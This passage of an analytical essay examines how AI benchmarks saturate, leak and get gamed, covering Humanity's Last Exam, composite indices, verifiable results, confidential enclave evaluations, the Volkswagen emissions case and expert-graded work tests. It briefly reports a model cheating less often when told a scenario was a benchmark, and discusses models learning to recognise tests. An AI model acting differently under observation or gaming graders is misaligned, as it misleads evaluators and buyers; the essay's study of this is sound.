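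Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge and of how often models make things up, in October 2026. It removed questions that it had published or that had become too easy, rewrote ambiguous ones and added new ones. Models' scores fell by an average of 2 points and a median of 0.6. Dropping easy questions should lower scores anyway, so the published questions had probably not inflated most models' results by much.

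Related tests offer a second check. A model that has learned physics should do well on another physics exam, unlike one that has memorised a particular exam. The third check is performance in real use, which is the slowest and hardest to score but the closest to what buyers want to know. These two checks can show that some of the improvement is real, but they rarely show how much.

### Humanity's Last Exam

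Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as an academic test intended to last. In the center's *Devising ML Metrics*, Hendrycks had advised designers to choose tasks on which current systems do badly, because researchers lose interest in a test once scores reach 90 percent.

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how they applied this advice. A contributor submitted a question with a short answer and a written solution. Software then put the question to as many as six leading models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored these and suggested changes, then the organisers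 and a group of trusted reviewers chose the final 2,500.

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also be a co-author. The prize money averages $200 per final question. Each surviving question got one to three first-round reviews. At the three to five minutes per review estimated in the instructions, that round alone would have taken between 650 and 3,250 hours.

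OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set in January 2025, at 8.0 percent. But the questions had been chosen because models including o1 failed them, so its score was low partly by design. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported a score of 74.2 percent with tools for Claude Fable 5.2.

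It is unclear how much of that rise is real, because evidence from fresh questions is missing, although the organisers kept a private set for this purpose and later added a second. A developer would settle most of the question by publishing its public and private scores side by side. Scores achieved "with tools" are harder to interpret, because a model that can search the web may find answers to questions that have been public for almost two years.

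The other two checks suggest that the improvement is real. The physics questions in CritPt are private, and the best models now score 61 to 72 percent on them. Outside tests, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and mathematics is the subject HLE emphasises most. Models that can do that are unlikely to have relied only on memorised exam answers. Most of the rise is therefore probably genuine, though the last few points are less certain.

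A high score is still weak evidence that a model can do ordinary work. In the same launch post, Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on paid freelance projects. Phan and colleagues had warned that high accuracy on HLE would not show that a model can do research independently, because the exam consists of closed questions with known answers.

### Wrong answers in the key

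Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Many questions were at the limit of a specialist's knowledge, so many solutions went unchecked. Before release, the organisers had experts audit two samples of 200 questions, and removed or revised doubtful types of question after the first audit. They estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4 percent of the public set.

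Outside critics then questioned the answers in biology, chemistry and health. A further review of those subjects found disagreement on about 18 percent of questions. The figure rises to 25 percent if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which Phan and colleagues say is close to the critics' own rule. They argue that several reviewers are necessary because one might know of a decades-old paper that the others missed. They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm from the literature, which may well be true but means that even another specialist has to take the contributor's word for them.

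The way HLE selected questions probably increased its share of wrong answers. It kept questions that models failed, and a model that answers correctly is marked as failing when the official answer is wrong. If 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and nearly all of those passed the filter, they would make up about 16 percent of the 13,000 questions that remained. The prizes also gave contributors a reason to care more about defeating the models than about being right. This is Goodhart's law applied to test writers, with model failure as the proxy for a hard, sound question.

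Wrong official answers also lower the score a perfect model would get. If the official answer were wrong on all of the disputed 15.4 percent of HLE questions, a perfect model would score about 85 percent, and Fable 5.2's score of 74.2 percent would mean it had answered 88 percent of the sound questions correctly. A perfect model would still score 100 percent if the contributors were right every time, so judging how close HLE is to saturation requires first deciding which experts to believe.

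The organisers later paid for reports of errors, hired students to solve a sample of questions in full, and promised a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. The updated version goes against Hendrycks's earlier advice that frequent updates are "counterproductive" because they make scores harder to compare over time.

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed HLE paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), in January. By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same two organisations, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. These scores are not comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2 percent, because HLE-Diamond has different questions and the models answered them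 without tools.

HLE-Diamond still separates the leading models, but only on its knowledge questions, where Opus 5.5 scored 58 percent and Astra scored 50 percent. Both scored 78 percent on the reasoning questions. Scores on the smaller set are also less precise, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 questions, compared with 0.9 on 2,500, for a model at 68 percent.

### Experts enter before the grading

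One HLE question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A lay reader can understand "68 percent" but cannot tell whether the official answer to this question is right, or whether knowing it matters.

Looking things up helps less than one might expect on GPQA, the science test from which GPQA Diamond comes. David Rein and colleagues, who built the test, gave its questions to skilled people from other fields with full access to the web. These participants got 34 percent right, compared with 65 percent for specialists in the subject and 25 percent expected from guessing.

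As tests become harder, readers have to trust specialists even before anyone grades an answer by hand. Much of the current Intelligence Index already depends on them. Industry experts built the projects in AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, and experts review every task in Terminal-Bench-Science. GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 grading criteria, all written by experts. Artificial Analysis also has to check the answer keys and grading methods. In September 2026 it corrected errors in the answer key of another document test and changed the grading of a coding test so that slow but correct programs no longer failed.

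This supports the second half of premise 4, that repairs bring specialists back in, more strongly than the fact that specialists write tests. Specialists have always written tests, but an educated outsider could look up many of the answers in MMLU. HLE has the fixed scoring rule that Porter's distrustful outsiders would demand, but they cannot check the answers it uses, so a score that looks impersonal depends on about 1,000 people having been right.

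Good benchmark questions are also scarce. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

Scoring models on consistency can slow saturation without making the questions harder. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models get 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt, which is close to saturation. Their scores range from 80.5 to 92.4 percent when they have to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question.

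This wider spread is partly arithmetic. A model that is right 96 percent of the time will get four independent attempts all right 85 percent of the time, while one that is right 98 percent of the time will do so 92 percent of the time. The gap grows from two points to seven, and the noise grows too. The stricter score is still meaningful because a business that automates a task needs it to work every time, and anyone can judge both the question and the answer. But it measures reliability on easy tasks, so a buyer cannot use it to tell whether a model can do specialist work.

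### Joining many tests into one number

Composite indices are another answer to saturation, because an index can remain useful after one of its tests saturates. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average, so a saturated test does it little harm but adds almost nothing to the comparison between models. If a test carries 10 percent of the weight and two models score 97 and 98 on it, that test separates their totals by only 0.1 points. The company has to keep replacing tests to keep the index useful.

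The index has changed its tests quickly. Version 4.2 added two tests in early September 2026. Version 4.3 followed three days later, replacing a banking test with one on automating office software and moving to a new edition of Terminal-Bench, according to the company's home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Version 5 added two more tests and upgraded three. By then, all nine tests were either new to the index since the start of September or in a new version.

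Scores from different versions are hard to compare, but in October Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, also combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The usual way to build such a scale is to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. In a simple version, a model of ability *C* answers a share 1 / (1 + e^(*D* − *C*)) of the questions correctly on a test of difficulty *D*. The table shows four models on an old test with *D* = 0 and a new one with *D* = 4.

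| Ability of the model | Score on the old test | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The two strongest models score almost the same on the old test but 38 points apart on the new one. Scores from models that have taken both tests show how much harder the new one is, so an early model and a recent one can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test. A saturated benchmark also stays useful as a record of the weaker models.

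The method assumes that ability is a single quantity, which is only roughly true. In October, six models each held first place on at least one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led on command-line work, scored 31 points below the best model on HLE-Diamond.

A more serious objection is that averaging removes only the errors that differ from test to test. Suppose all tests have errors of the same size, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of 0.3. The average of nine tests is only as accurate as the average of 2.6 independent ones. The average of a thousand is as accurate as that of 3.3 independent ones, which is about the limit for any number of tests.

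Benchmarks have a good deal in common. The tests in the Intelligence Index are mostly in English and mostly text, and their designers tend to choose tasks that the current leading models fail and that a program or a model can grade. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together carry 25 percent of the weight, overlap even more closely. Both have models work through a command line, so a developer that trained hard on command-line work could gain on both.

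If a shared distortion helps every model equally, the ranking stays correct, but the apparent rate of progress will be wrong. If it helps some developers more than others, the ranking will be wrong too, and the index will look more trustworthy than it is because so many tests give similar results. Adding one measure of a different kind would probably do more to correct this than adding ten similar benchmarks.

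## Public measures that resist gaming

Results that anyone can check are the measures least like a benchmark. They are also the natural place to look for a counterexample to premise 4, the claim that repaired metrics either fail too or need specialists to run and interpret them. A counterexample has to be a measure that outsiders can use and developers cannot easily inflate.

### Results that check themselves

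RSA encryption relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering the primes from their product is very hard. Since 1991 there has been a public list of such products for people to try to factor. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit number on that list, which he found with Claude on September 19. It was the second record in 16 days, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or as much computing as 30 graphics chips do in a year, as Eisele (2026) writes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

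A computer can check the answer in a fraction of a second, and a reader can check the last three digits by hand. The two factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, so the challenge number should end in 391, and it does. Nobody can inflate a result like this, because a wrong pair of factors won't multiply to the challenge number.

But multiplying the factors confirms only that they are correct. By Eisele's account, Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips. The multiplication doesn't show how much of the work that was, or how many other attempts failed. A buyer who wants to know how good the model is learns only that it helped with one hard task.

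A computer can also check every step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is 17 million lines long, far too long for a person to read. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without errors on the day of release, and that an independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose model had helped to find the proof, so it matters that other people repeated them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and that several checkers written by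 different people in different programming languages accepted it.

A computer cannot check whether the theorem is the one mathematicians care about. Suppose someone tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes a definition of "prime" that includes every odd number. Any even number is 1 plus an odd number, so the computer would accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless.

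The statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two separate tools then confirmed that the new proof proved exactly that statement. The release also covered a related family of functions, Dirichlet L-functions, for which it supplied its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines of all the statements clause by clause. Two of the statements rely on a strict inequality. If "greater than 0" read "at least 0", the statement would include cases that break the rule and would be false, but few lay readers would notice the difference.

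Expertise is still needed, but for a couple of dozen public lines and the definitions behind them rather than for 17 million lines. Readers of Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, have to trust specialists about the answers to 2,500 questions.

The factoring record refutes the strong reading of the argument. People have pursued it hard for 35 years, a layperson can understand it, and it still measures how large a number somebody can factor. This check is possible because success can be defined exactly in advance and the result itself proves success. Most of what buyers want lacks these features. Good medical advice can't be defined exactly in advance, since doctors disagree about what it is. No single answer can prove that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, because that is a claim about every possible conversation. Software falls in between. A test suite can check a program, but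 passing shows only that the program satisfies those particular tests, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench showed.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt defends ordinary benchmarks, which have no built-in proof, on different grounds. He accepts nearly every charge against them, including that they invite gaming, but stresses that they worked anyway. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay that previews his book on the subject, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistical theory required researchers to lock away their test questions. Researchers instead put the questions online and tuned models against them for years, and the field still advanced. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as thinking benchmarks are broken but fixable.

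Public benchmarks may resist gaming because models keep their rankings even when their scores don't hold up. The most direct evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht and colleagues collected new pictures for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. A gain of one point on the old pictures went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. The newest models tended to lose the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had only fitted models to the old pictures.

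Hardt adds that models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of thing, as they do on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

ImageNet is probably a better counterexample to the strong reading than the factoring record. Its score was a plain percentage, companies competed fiercely over it for most of a decade, and by Hardt's account it reliably supported real improvement throughout. But the ImageNot result concerns model designs, which researchers retrained on the new pictures, whereas a buyer chooses between finished products. The competitors in the ImageNet years had also mostly trained on the same pictures, so none of them could gain much advantage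 from training data.

Language models lack that safeguard, because each developer trains on its own collection of text and outsiders don't know what is in it. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a worse student has crammed. His remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. Suppose model A scores 70 and model B scores 75, but after identical practice A scores 82 and B scores 78. B's original lead then came from preparation. However, these adjusted scores are less relevant to a buyer, who will use the model as sold. The method also requires retraining each model, which ordinary leaderboard readers can't do and developers of closed models may not allow.

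Combining many tests causes further trouble. Hardt treats a benchmark made of several tasks as an election in which each task's ranking of the models counts as a vote, and voting theorists have long known that no method of combining such votes is perfect. As a result, adding weak models can change which strong model comes first. In the following example, the models are ranked by their average place on three tasks.

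| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 4th | 2.00 |
| B | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1.67 |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 2.67 |
| D | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 3.67 |

B wins. But without C and D, A would have come second on task 3, its average place would have been 1.33, and it would have beaten B, with no change in A or B. An index that averages the scores themselves avoids this reversal, although its order still depends on how much weight each test gets.

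Hardt's last worry is that models are becoming better than the people who grade them. Model judges are cheap, but they favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a sample of answers that people have graded. But when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would. With 500 answers graded by experts, a model judge can at best give the precision of 1,000, which is a useful saving but still requires experts.

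One popular proposal is the *dynamic benchmark*, a test that keeps changing. People look for questions that the current best model gets wrong, add them to the collection, train a new model on it and repeat the process. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, proves that models improve at first but that progress can stall after only three rounds, and that disagreement among the people who label the questions makes the problem worse. Having several such sequences feed into one another guarantees more progress but is much more complicated to run.

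The theorem shows that model quality stalls in a set-up where newly found failures go into training. It does not imply that a test with regularly replaced questions will rank models wrongly, and it doesn't cover an evaluator who replaces questions and keeps them secret.

### The confidential evaluation of August 2026

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, follows roughly that policy with AILuminate, a safety test with 24,000 human-written prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons' *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes a plan to retire prompts when statistics show they no longer separate models, and to replace them from a private reserve. The post cites an assessment that scored 26 AI benchmarks out of 100 on how long they are likely to stay useful. The median was 5. AILuminate scored 75, though MLCommons expects it to degrade too. MLCommons has an interest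 in reporting a high score for its own benchmark, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the benchmark's expected decline.

Private prompts are hard to keep secret from the developer of a closed model, because an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's computers, which then hold a copy. The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, but these are the developer's most valuable secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements handled this problem badly and protected the evaluator's secrets worst of all. In practice, evaluators relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to keep logs.

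On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that replaced some of that trust with hardware. Its partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, OpenMined and AVERI (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined is a non-profit that makes the software, and AVERI is a research institute that also proposes graded levels of AI audit. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025.

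The method described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) uses a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip's maker builds in a secret number, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave. Google and the evaluator each compare this fingerprint with the one they expect. If the fingerprints match, Google sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted prompts. The program runs only after both sides have approved it, and the results go to the agreed recipients.

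*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test in which Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses, and AVERI never saw the weights. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and graded them. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

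This keeps a confidential test out of the developer's next round of training, which is one way scores become inflated. In the multitask model, it reduces the developer's reward for work that helps only on the test. The encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing required. Trask and colleagues found that the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and on reviewing each other's code.

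They acknowledge that the guarantee was weaker than the method can provide. Some of Google's software for running the model was proprietary and would have taken too long to rewrite, so AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect all the code. Google's own services also checked the chip's signature. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. Here the cloud company also owned the model under test, so it was the party the evaluator most wanted to keep out.

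An enclave cannot protect questions that leaked before it was in use. The pilot avoided this problem by using new prompts, but if an evaluator put an old private test into an enclave, developers might already have the questions. The signed fingerprint also does not prove that customers get the model that was tested, so a developer could still submit a special version, as Meta did with Llama 4. Because the general categories of hazard are public, a developer can also train its models on its own prompts about the same hazards. Some of that training would make the model safer, but some would only teach it to recognise a test.

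Keeping test questions secret does not improve construct validity, and it can make a weak test harder to spot because outsiders can't read the questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reports that only 16 percent of the studies its researchers reviewed used statistical methods to compare models, a problem that encrypting the tests would not have fixed. Laypeople also have to trust whoever holds the questions, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* points out that some companies that run private tests also sell training data to developers, which may bias their evaluations.

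The pilot hid each side's property from the other, which "mutual privacy" describes more exactly than "double-blind". In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them know who received the treatment, so nobody's expectations can affect the result. AVERI's graders were not blind in that sense, because they were judging answers from a single model that had been agreed in advance. "World's first" also needs qualifying, because OpenMined's software had supported a similar trial by Anthropic and the British government's institute in 2024. That trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had a secret to protect.

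The pilot showed that two organisations can run a test this way, but Trask and colleagues report no scores for Gemini, so buyers do not yet have a score from it to use.

### Questions that a lay reader can judge

Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind benchmark of simple prompts, takes almost the opposite approach to specialist tests with hidden questions. In one published prompt, the model must look at a picture of a neon sign and give the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Anyone who can see the picture can work out the answer, decide whether the question is fair and judge whether a machine ought to get it right.

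Humanity's First Exam groups its prompts into 136 families of four related versions. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four correctly across repeated attempts, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The top five models solved every family at least once, so they lost points because they were inconsistent rather than because any family was too hard. Visual errors caused 73 percent of all wrong answers, and the most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects.

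Errors compound across the steps of a long job, as they do across repeated attempts. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the job, a model that gets each step right 96 percent of the time will fail more than half of all 17-step jobs. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will fail more than half of jobs once they reach 35 steps.

This score would be fairly hard to inflate because Google keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private and runs the test without internet access. Suppose a developer trained its model to answer all 112 public prompts correctly, and the model learned nothing else from them. A model that had passed 80.5 percent of families, the lowest score among the top five, would rise to about 84.5 percent if it had failed public and private families at the same rate, and higher if most of its failures were public. Four points could change its rank, but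 the top five are spread over 12 points. Training on new questions of the same kind would raise the score further, but a model that learned to count objects in any picture would have the skill the test is meant to measure.

The lay reader's advantage is partial, however, because she can check only the fifth of the prompts that are public, and developers can train on those. For the rest she has to trust Google, which also makes some of the models in the ranking. Google is offering $50,000 in merchandise to members of the public who find everyday questions that leading models still get wrong, so at least some future questions will come from outside the company. Kelly and colleagues set out to measure reliability on simple tasks, and this is about as good a public measure of that as one could hope for, but it doesn't help anyone choose a model for tax law.

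### How cheating led to a better emissions test

A better test exposed the best-known case of gaming a technical test outside AI. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. The official test was easy to recognise because it took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel Volkswagens on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached, and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the American limit. They published the results in 2014, and the scandal broke the following year.

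From September 2017, new car models in the European Union had to pass a test on real roads as well as in the laboratory, and from 2019 this applied to nearly all new cars. The instruments travel with the car, and traffic, hills and weather vary between trips, so it is much harder for software to distinguish the test from ordinary driving. Roadside sensors have since recorded far lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules.

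European officials had been working on a road test since 2011 because they already knew that cars were dirtier outside the laboratory, and the scandal mainly made the test harder to oppose. Governments still bargained hard over the emissions limit, even though it looked like an objective number, much as people had negotiated over the American engineers' dams. The first version let diesels emit 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80.

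Still, a company blatantly gamed this metric, and the metric that replaced it works better. The case fits the letter of premise 4, because specialists design the instruments and carry out the tests. It doesn't fit the conclusion, because the specialists maintain the metric and their judgement hasn't replaced it. They apply a published rule rather than deciding for themselves whether a car seems clean, and a buyer can use the result without understanding how the test works.

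The equivalent for AI is to measure models during ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. The need is similar because models can also behave differently under test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it cheated far less often in peralice's scenario if a line of text identified the scenario as a benchmark. But this is harder than measuring a gas with a portable instrument, because no instrument measures usefulness or honesty, and the records of a model's work mostly belong to its developer and its customers.

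### Gasser and colleagues on the decay of metrics

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, draw a gloomier lesson from the Volkswagen case. They argue that every metric becomes less reliable under enough pressure, that better tests only delay this, and that AI makes the problem worse than it is in schools or business. A model can adapt to a test without anyone telling it to, whereas a company needed engineers to work out how to beat one.

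Part of Gasser and colleagues' argument is well supported. A model trained with an automatic grader can learn to produce answers that the grader scores highly, and some models recognise tests. But a released model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so its score on the next one will rise only if the developer trains a new version. Their claim that models learn from an evaluation while it is going on and immediately improve is therefore wrong for most testing. The delay before a new version is trained gives evaluators time to replace their questions.

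The claim that all metrics decay is also too vague about time. A measure that decays within five months is a problem for a buyer, but one that lasts 35 years is not. The factoring record has not decayed at all, and ImageNet kept ranking designs correctly for years. The theory does not require every metric to decay either, because, as Skalse and colleagues stress, a hackable score will not necessarily be hacked.

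Their remedies would be sensible even if only most metrics, rather than all, decayed. They recommend several separate measures instead of a single total, so that a gain in one quality can't hide a loss in another. In their example of automated hiring, one measure tracks whether the system picks suitable people, another whether it selects at equal rates from different groups, and a third whether it performs as well on new kinds of applicant. A layperson can read three numbers nearly as easily as one, and deciding which matters most often takes the buyer's judgement about her own needs rather than a specialist's. Experts are needed more at an earlier stage, to choose measures that don't all share the same fault. The Hubble telescope went into orbit with a misshapen mirror because the instrument that tested the mirror was set up wrongly and nobody had made an effective independent check.

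Sunset clauses, under which a benchmark lapses unless someone shows that it still works, take almost no expertise to apply, because any reader can see that a score has passed its date. Choosing the date is harder. A two-year limit would have come too late for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned after 18 months. A one-year limit would have been soon enough for that benchmark but too late for SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended for only five months. Renewing a benchmark does require specialists, because somebody has to audit its questions first.

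The remedy that needs the most expertise is a standing review body that regularly checks whether each metric still tracks what it is supposed to. Gasser and colleagues suggest several warning signs for it to watch. A non-expert with a spreadsheet could find sudden saturation or a narrowing spread among the top models in public scores. Evidence that test questions have leaked into training usually takes a technical investigation. The most important sign is that scores rise while real-world results do not, and detecting it requires a separate measure of those results. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report, which found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release remain underdeveloped.

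They want social scientists and people affected by AI systems to join engineers in such reviews. They also want several evaluators with different incentives, so that no single company or interest can control the process. They concede that no existing institution can do this. For now, the public may learn that a major benchmark has stopped working only if a developer like OpenAI decides to audit it and publish the result.

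## Expert grading of open-ended work

Floor plans, audit reports and research papers have no answer key. Since 2025 several groups have tested AI systems on such work by asking specialists to judge the finished product, usually by comparing it with what a human professional made from the same instructions. This is the most direct way expert judgement has returned to AI evaluation. The groups often combine the specialists' verdicts into a published percentage, so the result is still a public metric.

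### From finished work to a percentage

Two benchmarks from October 2025 show how the procedure works. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests professional office work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests freelance projects and comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the two organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam.

The organisers first collect the kind of work that professionals do. For GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through at least three human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and compared models on them. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 complete projects, including video games, product designs and architectural plans.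 Most came from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each.

The AI then produces its own version from the same brief and files the human received. In GDPval, graders from the relevant occupation ranked the versions without being told who made them. The writing could sometimes reveal the source, because OpenAI's models overused dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders for the Remote Labor Index knew which version was human, because they used it as a reference. They had to decide whether the AI's version met the brief as well as the human's did, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the human's version had minor flaws, they had to accept similar flaws in the AI's.

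Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that an AI's work could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. A single overall verdict avoids this problem and lets a grader stop at the first fault that disqualifies the work.

Because graders disagree, both studies had three of them judge each piece of work, and the Remote Labor Index used the majority verdict. Suppose an AI attempts four projects. Two of three graders pass the first, one passes the second, one passes the third and nobody passes the fourth. By majority vote, the AI's success rate is 25 percent. Counting all twelve verdicts separately would give 33 percent. Either method is reasonable, but a reader comparing two benchmarks needs to know which one each used.

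The final number is easier to interpret than most benchmark scores. A manager is more likely to understand "as good as a professional on 25 percent of jobs" than a score of 25 percent on MMLU. Patwardhan and colleagues add that such a score need never saturate, because they could replace the human's work with that of ever stronger models. The test would then stay useful to developers, but it would no longer show the manager how a model compares with a person.

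### How far the graders agree

GDPval's experts agreed with one another on 71 percent of comparisons. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts on 66 percent. This five-point difference understates how much better the experts are. If every comparison has one right verdict out of two and graders err independently, these rates imply that each expert is right about 82 percent of the time and the automated grader about 75 percent, so the automated grader makes roughly 40 percent more errors. A majority of three such experts would be right 92 percent of the time. Asking the same automated grader three times would help much less, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

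Because expert graders are expensive, researchers have replaced them with AI models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to grade GDPval tasks. It also compared three models as judges and found that any two gave the same verdict 72 to 77 percent of the time, at least as often as the experts agreed with one another. This agreement does not show that the verdicts were correct, because the models could share a bias, such as a preference for long reports.

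Graders for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4 percent of the time on whether a project passed. Agreement was easy to reach because almost all the AI work in the study was bad. Two graders who each failed 97 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. When graders had to say which of two AI versions was better, or call it a tie, they agreed on 56.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

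Two checks give better reasons to trust the low pass rate. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every piece of AI work that the graders had passed. Two of the researchers also regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the graders had wrongly failed.

### The choice of tasks

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out in the same month, and in both, people judged whether the AI's work was at least as good as a human's. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model on GDPval, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. The best system on the Remote Labor Index, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects (six of 240).

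Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. GDPval tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and the instructions supply all the context. Projects in the Remote Labor Index average 29 hours, although half take less than 11.5, and many call for video, sound or three-dimensional models. A non-specialist could have spotted some of the failures, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or the corrupted files in 17.6 percent of the AI's deliveries.

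Both percentages cover only some kinds of work, so neither is the share of all human work that AI can do. The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that involve teamwork or talking to the client, which are presumably harder for AI. It also leaves out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. GDPval excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge or on communication between people.

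The same problem affects commercial products. Careful grading can't make up for test tasks that don't resemble the buyer's work. *There is no free benchmark*, by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, describes an academic test in which a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters made things up in 33 percent of its answers. The company replied that its own testing had found an error rate of 10 percent. The two tests may have asked different questions, but outsiders can't tell, because the company did not explain how it had built its test.

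### Partial credit and accepted work

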